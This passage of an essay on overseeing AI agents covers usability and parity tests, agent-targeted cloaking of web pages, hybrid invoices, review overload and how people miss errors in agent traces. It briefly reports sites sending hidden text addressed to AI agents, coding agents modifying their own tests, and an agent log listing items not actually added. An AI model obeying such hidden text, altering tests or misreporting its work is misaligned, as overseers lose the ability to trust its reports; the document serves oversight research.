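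Adding more labels does not guarantee better pages. Developers add information to the accessibility tree with a set of code attributes called ARIA. Ott notes that the use of ARIA grew by 27% in 2026, the same year that errors rose. In 2025, pages with ARIA averaged 57 errors, compared with 27 on pages without it. WebAIM cautions that pages with ARIA also tend to be more complex, so ARIA may not be the cause. Still, a developer who rushes to add attributes for agents could easily add wrong ones.

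The more basic objection is that once a shop has an API or an MCP server, agents can order through that, and the shop gains nothing from them by labelling the buttons on its page. The hopeful argument is therefore strongest for human-only services, where agents have to use the same page as everyone else, and much weaker for agent-first services, where overseers most need help. Nobody seems to have compared the accessibility of websites before and after they added an interface for agents, which would be the obvious way to settle this.

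### A usability test for overseers

An overseer can test directly whether a human path works by giving people checks to do and watching what happens. There seems to be no standard test of this kind for people who oversee agents, but the studies above provide most of what one would need.

The testers should resemble the service's real overseers and should not have helped build it. For the payment service, they should be accounts clerks, plus an outside auditor if auditors are meant to use the same path. Each tester uses an ordinary account on a test copy of the service, has the invoices to hand, and gets no help from an agent. At least one should be an experienced screen reader user. The U.S. Access Board's *Web-based Intranet and Internet Information and Applications (1194.22)* warns that screen reader novices can get inaccurate results, because they blame the page for problems caused by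 their own unfamiliarity with the program.

Each check should have an end state that an observer can verify, as the tasks Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues used did. Some records should contain deliberate errors. Hong and Kacorri could count the mistakes their app made on its own, but a test copy of the payment service may not contain any. The other records should be correct, so that a tester who rejects everything does not get a perfect score.

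| Check | Finished when | Mistakes to count |
|---|---|---|
| Find the payment for a given invoice | The tester has written down the recorded amount | Wrong payment or wrong amount |
| Compare ten payments with their invoices | The tester has accepted or rejected all ten | Errors missed; correct payments rejected |
| Find out who changed a supplier's bank details | The tester has named the person or agent and the date | Wrong name or date |
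| Reverse a payment | The service shows it as reversed | Wrong payment, or a reversal that never went through |
| Export last quarter's payments | The tester has a file with every payment in it | Missing payments or missing columns |

The observer records whether the tester finished without help, how long it took and what mistakes they made. Separating testers who gave up from those who wrongly thought they had finished is useful because a clerk who gives up will probably tell somebody, while one who wrongly believes that a payment has been reversed will not. Peng and colleagues made the same distinction when they scored their agent.

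The observer should also ask how sure the tester was of each answer, since people rarely recheck answers they feel sure of, and should note where each tester got stuck rather than rely on complaints. In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), participants often blamed their own camera work when the AI had failed. A clerk who can't find a payment may also assume that the fault is theirs.

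A small test can reveal a broken page, but it can't prove that a page is good. Suppose five testers each face four deliberate errors and catch all 20. If every error had the same chance *p* of being missed, the probability of catching all 20 would be (1 − *p*)²⁰. This stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 14%, so a perfect score is compatible with missing one error in seven. If the testers caught all 60 of 60 errors, that 14% limit would fall to about 5%. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than these figures suggest, because one tester's results are not independent of each other.

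The time each comparison takes determines how many payments a clerk can check. If a comparison takes four minutes and the clerk has an hour a day, the clerk can check 15 payments, which is 5% of the total if the agent makes 300 a day. A redesign that doubles the time per check halves this share, even if every tester still finishes. There is no accepted pass mark, so the overseer has to set one before the test, based on what a missed error would cost.

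The records also show what to repair. If testers never reach the amount, or reach it only after ten minutes, the page needs work. If they accept a payment with 10,000 on the screen and an invoice for 1,000 in their hand, a better page may not be enough, and they may need training. The company should repeat the test after each major release, with at least some new testers. Hong and Kacorri's participants got faster the second time without catching more errors, so returning testers could make a page seem easier to use when it had not improved.

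## Testing whether the person and the agent are shown the same thing

Direct inspection depends on parity, meaning that a person and an agent get the same information and options from a service. Without parity, a clerk can find the right page, read it correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the service gave the agent something different.

Suppose the company's agent also orders supplies. It buys toner from a supplier's website for 1,015, but when the clerk opens the same page, the total is 1,000. If the website adds a delivery charge only for agents, the clerk will blame the agent for a mistake it did not make. The more dangerous error is to approve a purchase that should have been questioned. The clerk may do this after reading that buyers can cancel within a day, when the agent accepted a version of the page with no right to cancel.

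Pages also change for ordinary reasons. The supplier may have raised the price in the hour between the agent's visit and the clerk's. A parity test has to distinguish such changes from cases where the site treats the agent and the person differently, and a recent study of public websites shows how.

### Paired visits to popular websites

*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) compares what websites send to a browser with what they send to a visitor that declares itself an AI agent. A program requesting a web page can identify itself in a short text called the User-Agent string, as OpenAI's page fetcher does with the name ChatGPT-User. The researchers sent requests as Chrome and under 15 other identities, including eight AI names, Firefox and an invented research bot, and kept nearly everything else about the requests the same.

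Their program visited each page as Chrome, then under the other names in random order, then as Chrome again, all within a minute or two. Comparing the first and last Chrome copies shows how much the page changes by itself. The program also made a third Chrome visit at a random point in the sequence. The website should treat that visit the same as the other two, so any difference the test reports there is a false alarm.

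The researchers measured the difference between two copies, *δ*, by breaking the main text into overlapping five-word sequences. *δ* is the share of all the distinct sequences that appear in only one of the two copies. If *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the first and last browser copies and *A* is the agent's copy, the agent's displacement is

Δ = min[*δ*(*B*₁, *A*), *δ*(*B*₂, *A*)] − *δ*(*B*₁, *B*₂).

Suppose a news page has rotating headlines, so its two browser copies differ by 0.10, and the agent's copy differs from the closer of them by 0.12. The displacement is 0.12 minus 0.10, or 0.02, which is below the threshold of 0.05, so the test doesn't flag the page. A separate measure counts words that appear in the agent's copy but in neither browser copy, again after subtracting ordinary change. The researchers set the thresholds so that the extra Chrome visit would trigger a flag on no more than 1% of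 sites, and it did so on 0.9%.

The repeated visits matter because they show how much sites change between visits. When the researchers counted any difference in text from the first Chrome copy, they flagged 7.2% of sites for the extra Chrome visit and 7.7% to 8.9% for the visits under AI names. An auditor who used this method would have accused hundreds of websites of treating agents differently, when nearly all of the differences were ordinary change.

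### Refusals were common and altered pages were rare

The study started from the 10,000 most popular domains in October 2026. Many of these returned no web page to Chrome or duplicated another site, so the results cover 4,705 sites. Of these, 74% gave a visitor that declared itself ChatGPT-User the same page they gave Chrome, 5% gave it an altered page and 21% refused it. The study also used other identities for comparison.

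| Declared identity | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered a page |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, extra visit | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |

Most of the altered pages have little to do with AI. An unknown bot got an altered page on 2.9% of sites, so Chen and colleagues attribute only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points to the AI names. Refusals depended much more on the name, but websites refused a visitor that claimed to be Google's search crawler as often as they refused visitors with AI names.

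To find out what triggered the refusals, the researchers varied the declared name, the software and the network separately on 1,028 sites. Of these sites, 19.3% refused a full browser that identified itself as ChatGPT-User. A simpler program that identified itself as Chrome was refused by 10.4%, so some sites also turn away anything that isn't a full browser. When a site refused the simpler program under an AI name, changing the name to Chrome removed the refusal in 61% of cases. Using a home internet connection instead of a university network lowered the refusal rates by three or four percentage points.

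The visitor in these tests only claimed to be an agent. Websites can check such a claim because large AI companies publish the network addresses of their fetchers. The researchers could not send requests from those addresses, so they asked Anthropic's real fetcher to retrieve 326 pages, including 180 that sites had refused to serve to the test visitor when it called itself Claude-User. The real fetcher received 77% of those 180 pages. It declined to fetch another 14% because of the site's published rules or an opt-out, and the sites blocked 2%.

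Most of these websites were therefore refusing a visitor whose claimed identity they couldn't verify. The 21% figure probably overstates how often websites refuse a well-known company's agent, although the researchers tested only one company's fetcher. It may be about right for agents that a small firm builds from open software. The estimate for altered pages could be too low, because the test would have missed most websites that show special content only to verified agents.

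An overseer usually cannot learn about these refusals from a website's stated policy. Sites publish instructions for automated visitors in a file called robots.txt, but 88% of the refusals of AI fetchers came from sites whose file did not exclude them. Many sites rely on companies such as Cloudflare and Akamai to deliver their pages and filter their visitors. Sites that use these two companies made up 49% of the sites in the study but 75% of the refusals. So a supplier's staff may not know that their website turns agents away.

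When the agent and the browser received different pages, language models usually gave different answers. Chen and colleagues had six models summarise pages and answer a question about them, first from the agent's copy and then from the browser's. Another model judged whether the two responses would give a user materially different information. When the site had refused the agent, the share of answers that differed materially was 83 to 100 percentage points higher than for two browser copies of the same page. When the agent's copy was a shortened version, the share was 61 to 78 points higher.

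Deliberate messages to agents were rare. The researchers found four sites that sent agents text addressed to AI systems but left it out of the browser's copy. One of them, a major news publisher, sent agents a bank's sponsored text that it sent to neither browsers nor Google's crawler. A reader who asked an assistant to summarise an article there could get the bank's message and be unable to find it on the page.

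### What public pages leave out

The study covered home pages and up to two other public pages per site, and it excluded login, cart, search and legal pages. It therefore did not measure parity on the pages where agents do most of the things an overseer worries about, such as a clerk's payment page or the page where an agent confirms an order.

The results from public pages are some reason to check shops more closely. Shopping sites altered a page for the AI names in 7.5% of cases and travel sites in 8.4%, compared with 3.1% for software and documentation sites, though the travel figure comes from only 83 sites. It isn't clear whether this pattern continues after login. By then the supplier knows the customer's account and may ignore the software's stated name, but it has more to gain from changing an offer.

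The method can also overlook a payment of 10,000 in place of 1,000, even though it can find a missing paragraph. On a page of 500 words, changing one figure in the middle of the text changes five of the 496 five-word sequences. The difference is 10/501, or about 0.02, which is below the threshold. The measure of added words would probably miss the change too, because it ignores sentences that mostly match the browser's copy. An overseer should compare the important figures one by one, and use overall similarity only to find pages that deserve a closer look.

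### A parity test for one order page

An overseer can run a small version of this test on a service the company uses. One advantage over the study is that the overseer can test the company's real agent instead of a program that uses an agent's name. As with redoing a payment, the test should stop before the final confirmation or use a test account.

The overseer first lists the fields and options that matter, such as the total, the payee and the right to cancel. The clerk then opens the order page in a browser, the agent opens it, and the clerk opens it again, all within a few minutes. Both use the same account permissions, basket and delivery address. The overseer needs a copy of what the service sent the agent, saved as a page, a screenshot or an API reply, because the agent's own summary may be mistaken.

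The clerk should start a fresh browser session for each visit. Shops often test two versions of a page and keep each visitor on one of them, so two visits in the same session could match even though other customers see something else.

For an order of 20 toner cartridges, the results might look like this:

| Field | Browser, first visit | Agent | Browser, last visit | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
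| Price per cartridge | 50 | 50 | 50 | Same |
| Cartridges in stock | 212 | 209 | 208 | Ordinary change |
| Delivery | 0 | 15 | 0 | Possible different treatment |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,015 | 1,000 | Follows from the delivery charge |
| Cancel within a day | Offered | Missing | Offered | Possible different treatment |

The stock figure differs in all three copies but falls steadily, as it would if other customers were buying. The delivery charge is more suspicious because it is the same in both browser visits but different in the agent's copy.

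One such result could still be due to chance. If the shop showed the charge to a random half of all sessions, the probability of getting no charge, a charge and no charge in that order would be ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. The probability of getting the same pattern in three separate tests would be one in 512. Three tests on different days take little effort and give the overseer a much stronger case to put to the supplier.

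The clerk can then look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. The developer tools in most browsers let the clerk open the page under the agent's name. If the delivery charge appears, the name triggers it. If it doesn't, the clerk can try the network the agent uses, and then check how the agent places the order. An agent that orders through an API may leave the delivery option blank and get a paid courier by default, while the page selects free delivery. The company would still pay the 15, though the cause would be careless design rather than a trick.

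The same field-by-field comparison works when the agent uses an API instead of loading a page. The overseer checks the API's reply against the page and looks for fields that appear in only one of them. A missing field can matter as much as a different value. If the reply has no cancellation terms, for example, the agent could not have taken them into account.

Some agent products do not save what the service sent, so the overseer can only imitate the agent. The result from Anthropic's fetcher shows how misleading this can be, because a website may refuse the imitation but admit the real agent. A company that expects to check an agent's purchases should find out whether the product saves what services send before buying it.

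### Invoices that contain two versions

Some documents contain a version for people and a version for machines, and the two can differ. ZUGFeRD, a German invoice format, is a common example. E-Rechnung-Bund's *What is a ZUGFeRD invoice?* explains that the format places structured invoice data inside a PDF. A person reads the PDF, while accounting software or an agent can read the data, which is written in XML.

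Germany has an official rule for when the structured data in an invoice disagree with the part a person can read. Until the end of 2024, the part a person could read took precedence. The Bundesministerium der Finanzen's *Ausstellung von Rechnungen nach § 14 UStG* (2024), a letter from the finance ministry to the state tax authorities, reversed this for the new system of mandatory electronic invoices between German businesses, where the structured data now prevail over the PDF. The ministry also redefined "readable" in the VAT rules to mean machine-readable for electronic invoices, and suppliers do not have to provide a version for people.

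Businesses have had to be able to receive these invoices since January 2025. The duty to send them takes effect in stages. Suppliers can generally still use paper or an ordinary PDF until the end of 2026, or until the end of 2027 if their turnover in the previous year was €800,000 or less. A second letter, the Bundesministerium der Finanzen's *Einführung der obligatorischen elektronischen Rechnung bei Umsätzen zwischen inländischen Unternehmern* (2025), added the rule of precedence to the ministry's general VAT guidance.

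Suppose a supplier's faulty software writes 1,000 in the PDF and 10,000 in the structured data. The agent reads the data and pays 10,000. The clerk opens the invoice, sees 1,000 and concludes that the agent misread it, but the agent correctly read the version that prevails for VAT. The buyer can reclaim VAT only on the basis of that version. The letters deal with tax and do not settle what the company owes the supplier, so the clerk needs the order or the contract to determine that.

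The ministry's rules allow small differences, such as rounding or a shortened description. If the PDF shows a different tax amount or describes a different product, it may count as an additional invoice, and the supplier may owe tax on it too. The ministry lists deliberate manipulation as one possible cause of such differences.

Validation software solves only part of the problem. It can test whether an invoice follows the required format and whether its figures are consistent, such as whether the tax amount matches the stated rate. But according to the 2025 letter, an invoice with the wrong tax rate can pass, and validation does not replace the recipient's duty to check that an invoice is complete and correct. An invoice for 10,000 with the right tax on that amount would presumably pass too.

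The clerk should therefore open the structured data in a viewer that makes it readable, and compare it with the PDF. Where the two differ, or where there is no PDF, the clerk can check the data against the order, the delivery note or the contract. The ministry recommends such matching, by hand or by software, to link an invoice to what the supplier delivered. Companies must also keep the structured part unaltered for eight years, which helps an auditor check later what the agent read.

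Other countries may choose a different rule. EY (2026) reported in April that the European Commission's explanatory notes on electronic invoicing were still in draft and needed clearer guidance on using hybrid invoices for trade between member states. The Commission planned to publish them in 2027. Until then, an overseer who handles invoices from several countries should not assume that the German order of precedence applies to all of them.

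### Company accounts in a single file

From 2028, Companies House will require accounts as labelled web pages, which reduce the risk that people and software get different figures. The pages use inline XBRL, a format based on the XBRL standard for labelling financial data. If a page shows revenue of 10,000, an invisible tag around the figure identifies it as revenue and records the period and currency. Software extracts the figure from the same place a person reads it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission and the EU's system for company reports also use the format, according to XBRL International's *Inline XBRL Block Tagging 1.0*.

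This is a better design than a PDF with separate data, because correcting the visible figure normally corrects the extracted one too. But it doesn't remove every error. XBRL International (2021), which maintains the standard, published a series on common mistakes after analysing hundreds of European reports.

When a page's formatting made a number hard to tag, some companies brought back the problem of two versions by putting a copy of the number in a hidden part of the file and tagging the copy. XBRL International warns that nothing then guarantees that the tagged value matches the displayed one, and that a person using a viewer for tagged reports cannot see which number carries the tag. The practice breaks the specification, but software that processes the reports does not have to check for it.

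A report may also state the same fact in several places with different values, which XBRL International calls "inconsistent duplicates". A person might read one value in the summary while an agent takes another from a table near the end, and both would have read the report accurately. Companies filing in the EU have also had to tag whole blocks of text since 2023. When a page is heavily styled, it is unclear how closely the text extracted from these blocks should resemble what a reader sees.

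The tag on a figure can be wrong even when the figure is right. *XBRL-based Reports, Audit, Report Quality* (2024), a post on a blog about digital financial reporting, argues that technical errors are now rare because software makers test their products against a shared set of cases, and that the remaining errors concern accounting concepts and how they relate. If a company tags its gross profit as net profit, a person sees the correct words beside the figure, but an agent that relies on the tags misreads the company's earnings. This is one author's judgment, but it fits how the format works, since a technically valid tag can still describe the wrong thing.

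An overseer can check a report by extracting the tagged values with separate software and comparing the important ones with the page. The comparison should cover the number, label, period, currency and scale. In a table headed "thousands", for example, the tag has to turn 10 into 10,000. The company should explain any tagged value that does not appear on the page.

### When approvers see a false screen

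The differences described so far mostly come from filters, defaults and careless software, but an attacker can also create one on purpose. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the US Federal Bureau of Investigation attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit required several people to approve large transfers. Its chief executive, Ben Zhou, said on the day of the theft that all the signers had seen the correct destination address on their screens, but that the instruction they signed gave away control of the funds.

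No AI agent was involved, but the approvers were in the same position as a clerk who approves an agent's payment on the service's own screen. Adding more approvers did not help because they all relied on the same false display. An earlier parity test would not have helped either, because it shows only what the service displayed on the day of the test. For payments large enough to justify the trouble, the approver needs to read the actual instruction on a separate device, using software that does not rely on the service being checked for what it displays.

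## Redoing the agent's tasks by hand, and reading its log instead

A clerk who redoes a payment works out the amount from the invoice before looking at any screen, so a false display like the one at Bybit cannot influence the clerk's figure. Redoing the work is the strongest check a person can make, but it also requires the most from the service, which has to let people prepare the work by hand. If the service doesn't allow this, the clerk can usually still read the agent's trace. How much weaker that check is depends on how many errors people find in traces.

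### How to redo a sample of tasks

Redoing everything would defeat the purpose of having an agent, so the overseer redoes a sample. Part of the sample should be random. If the agent makes 6,000 payments a month, 300 random ones give a fair picture of the whole, but they have only a one in 20 chance of including the largest payment. The overseer should therefore also redo every payment above a set amount, and every change to a supplier's bank details. It's best to keep the two sets of results separate, because the error rate among large payments is a poor guide to the rate among small ones.

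The overseer should draw the sample after the agent has finished. Otherwise the people who run the agent could take extra care with the chosen payments.

The clerk then gets the original invoice and the instructions the agent was given, but not the agent's answer, because someone who has just seen 10,000 may well find 10,000 on the invoice too. The clerk should not work from the agent's transcription of the invoice either, since that would pass on any misreading. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, pays experts to do its test tasks and compares agents with them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the experts generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents.

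If the two answers differ, the agent may still be right, so a second person who doesn't know which answer is whose should go back to the invoice and decide. Sometimes both answers will be acceptable because the instructions were vague, and then the instructions need fixing. Matching answers can also be wrong, as when a clerk and an agent both trust a forged invoice and agree on the wrong payment.

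Some actions, such as making a payment or emailing a customer, can't be repeated just to check them, so the clerk needs a draft mode or a test copy of the service. If the service has neither, the clerk can write down what they would have entered and compare it with the service's record. The overseer also needs to save the information the agent had at the time, since prices may change before the clerk redoes an order.

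### How many tasks to redo

Suppose a share *p* of the agent's payments is wrong. A random payment is right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* random payments are all right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The sample therefore contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1% of payments are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. To raise this chance to 95%, the overseer solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *p* is the error rate and *n* is the sample size. This gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or 299 payments after rounding up.

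This assumes the clerk notices every error in the sample. The clerk may misread the same smudged figure as the agent, or see a difference and explain it away. If the clerk notices only 75% of errors, the share of payments that lead to a noticed error falls from 1% to 0.75%, and the overseer needs a sample of 398 payments. The same calculation gives the other numbers below.

| Share of tasks that are wrong | Checker notices every error | Checker notices 75% | Checker notices 50% |
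|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 39 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 79 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 398 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,993 | 5,990 |

*Number of randomly chosen tasks needed for a 95% chance of noticing at least one error.*

An overseer who redoes 299 payments perfectly and finds no errors can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. With 6,000 payments a month, that could still be more than 50 wrong payments. Checking a sample helps estimate the error rate but corrects few of the errors. If 60 of the 6,000 payments were wrong, a sample of 299 would contain about three of them on average, and the other 57 would remain uncorrected.

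The result also applies only to the period and agent version that the sample came from. After the vendor changes the model, the overseer has to start again.

This check takes longer as agents improve. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the clerk has to redo 2,995 payments instead of 299. At ten minutes each, that takes about 500 hours instead of about 50.

### The cost of redoing long tasks

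Payments are short tasks, but agents increasingly do long ones. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. These horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, but a skilled person who checked a 27-hour task by redoing it would still need about 27 hours.

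Redoing 299 tasks of 27 hours each would take one person about 8,100 hours, or nearly four years of 40-hour weeks. If the agent fails half the time, an overseer wouldn't need to redo that many, because five tasks would include at least one failure 97% of the time. Checking by hand takes the most time when tasks are long and the agent nearly always gets them right, because errors are rare and each attempt to find one takes days.

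METR has the same difficulty. It reports the task lengths at which agents succeed 50% and 80% of the time, but not 99%, which is closer to the reliability a company would want from an agent that pays its bills. METR explains that a 99% figure would require many more tasks. These tasks would also have to be very short, which makes it harder to measure reliably how long people take to do them.

Even METR, which specialises in this work, seldom has people do the longest tasks. In January, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes the resulting uncertainty. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. It warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were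 unreliable with the tasks it had before the November update.

The human baselines also have weaknesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data and points out that some human times rest on only a few attempts, and that some tasks have no successful human attempt. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, although it would hardly change the doubling time. According to a forum post, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR plays down its figures on how reliably people succeed because its participants had little incentive to finish long tasks. A company could easily have the same problem, because an employee who spends three days redoing work that the agent has already delivered has little reason to do it well.

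How easily an overseer can redo an agent's work depends more on whether it can be split into independent parts than on its total length. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A month of payments is similar, because a clerk can redo any one payment without redoing the others. Finding out why a company's accounts don't balance is different, because each discovery determines where to look next. The overseer can still redo single calculations, but if the agent made a mistake on the first day about where to look, its conclusion may be false even though every later calculation is correct.

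Some tasks have no single correct answer, so a person can't check the agent's work by redoing it and comparing the results. METR had models design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The staff could judge the tests only by reading the designs. If a person had designed another test, it would have been different, but the difference wouldn't have shown that the model's test was flawed.

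### When there is more to review than people can read

Most organisations have somebody look over an agent's work and approve it, rather than redo it. Software companies keep good records of these reviews, because programmers submit each change to the code as a "pull request", which a colleague can comment on and approve before it goes into the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company whose technology chief had set the goal of doubling output with AI. Pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

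The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that an automated reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical human reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without commenting roughly doubled.

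An approval without comments doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a careful reviewer may have had nothing to add. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, rose per developer but fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, so lighter review doesn't seem to have let in a lot of bad code. But reverts reflect only the mistakes that somebody found, and He and colleagues say their measures could miss defects and code that is hard to maintain.

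He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month. Those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and they took about 20% longer to get from the first review to approval and merging, so reviewers were not simply being lenient with AI. The problem seems to have been the number of changes, and telling overseers to be more careful does not give them more time to review.

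*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people caused it. For pull requests from people who run whole fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, to below 30%. Their rate was already low before they used these tools, so agents explain only part of the difference between them and other contributors.

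Developers also use AI to help them review code. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% had used it to understand a pull request or guide their review. This may well help them keep up, but a reviewer who reads only an AI's explanation of AI-written code no longer inspects the code directly.

Approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them because there are so many, is a familiar worry about agents' permission prompts. These figures come from code review, so the rates may not carry over to permission prompts. A prompt to pay 10,000 is much quicker to read than a code change. But a code reviewer can usually see the whole change, while a prompt may show the clerk only an amount and a name. A clerk who has to answer 300 prompts in a day, nearly all of them correct, is unlikely to check each one against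 its invoice.

### What people miss when they read a trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find an agent's mistakes from its trace. The researchers used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent operates a web browser. Its trace shows the plan, each action and the reason for it, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

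In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at the same time and could watch, step in or try again. One task was to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, and the agent succeeded in eight of nine completed attempts. In the remaining attempt, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read and believed the log, which listed three items as added, but the cart in the browser contained only two. The participant could have seen this by looking at the cart, but a service with no human path would have no cart to look at, and the log would be the only account of the order.

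Another task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common reason, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed this, but none of them arrived at the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed.

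The aquarium's prices changed from day to day, and the three participants who noticed wanted to handle this differently, for example by using the average or the weekend price. A person who redid the task could have got a different result from the agent's without either being wrong. Redoing the task would still have been a useful check, because the person would have discovered that the question had no single answer.

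Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter designs. Its participants saw a finished task and decided whether the agent's answer was correct. They could still open the original trace.

| Design | What it showed | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | A diagram of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
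| Citation | A short explanation linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The ranking is weak evidence because the percentages for wrong answers match only 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each design also had its own set of tasks, so one set may have been easier. Participants' poor performance with all three designs is more striking. They knew their job was to look for errors, but even with the best design they misjudged about a third of the wrong answers.

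Participants often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". The trace of the clerk's misread invoice would look just as reasonable.

The researchers wrote the summaries by hand and followed the trace even where it was wrong. If the trace wrongly recorded that the agent had met a requirement, the checklist showed it as met. An automatic summary based only on the trace would presumably repeat such errors.

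The agent in the second study ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and current agents would make fewer of these mistakes. But the studies are about whether people notice mistakes, and a better agent does not obviously make them easier to notice. Its remaining errors are likely to be more plausible, and people who rarely find one may get out of practice at checking.

### Shortcuts in ordinary work

Study participants know that somebody is watching how well they check. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 developers in July and August 2025 how they oversee agents in their jobs. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

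The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They did most of their checking afterwards and had found ways to shorten it. They often judged the agent's work by its plan, assuming the agent had followed it. One developer said that only the end result mattered, but described checking it by looking at the plan.

They also took passing tests as proof that the code was right. One developer had the agent run the tests and show the results because they were easier to review than the code. This is reasonable if the tests are good and nobody has tampered with them, but *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) warns that coding agents may modify their own tests. Similarly, the service's "payment accepted" message shows that the payment was valid, but not that the amount was correct.

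A third habit among developers was to skim summaries, file lists or function names and look closer only if something seemed odd. Skimming can catch a missing file, but not a wrong digit in a familiar place, because that doesn't look odd.

Finally, the developers trusted the agent more when they knew less. One who had never used a software library said they usually had to trust the model about it. Another ran the same request through two agents and felt safer when the results were similar, which helps only if the agents don't make the same mistake. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes a more extreme case, in which someone with no formal training in software engineering used an agent to build a working healthcare platform. She could not have built it alone, so she could not have redone the work to check it, and reviewing all the code was not realistic either.

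Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair given how much there is to read. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites a developer whose weekly output had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. Some people still review all the code. One of the 17 read and approved every line because colleagues would make decisions that relied on knowing exactly how the code worked. Another pointed out that a person has to review everything again after each fix, since the agent may have changed other things.

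The interviews can't show how often the shortcuts let errors through, and these developers mostly gave agents small tasks. Agents now do much longer ones, which probably makes the shortcuts more tempting.

### Whether better traces and questions would help

Perhaps people miss errors because today's traces are poor. Agent systems are new, and their designers have only begun to work out what people need to check an agent's work. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that agents should produce material suited to the task and to the person checking it. For example, an agent that processes data might add a short note on how it handled missing values. The paper leaves open how to measure whether such material works.

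Agents could also ask about the few decisions that matter, instead of asking permission for everything. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs getting through review, but most did not want frequent interruptions. Eleven preferred to check in at key milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected happened. Peng and colleagues built an agent for blind users that paused when it detected a choice, and it led to better results.

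Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested the first idea in their third study. They linked each entry in the checklist and the list of assumptions, which had done best, to the matching step and screenshot in the trace. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half with this design and half with the ordinary trace. The agent ran on GPT-5, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New design |
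|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all answers | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when participants missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new design saved time but did not meaningfully improve accuracy. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with both the ordinary trace and the new design. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new design only because nobody rejected a right answer, whereas two people had done so with the ordinary trace. Participants who missed an error were also more confident with the new design, perhaps because of its green check marks, and a clerk who feels sure has little reason to look further.

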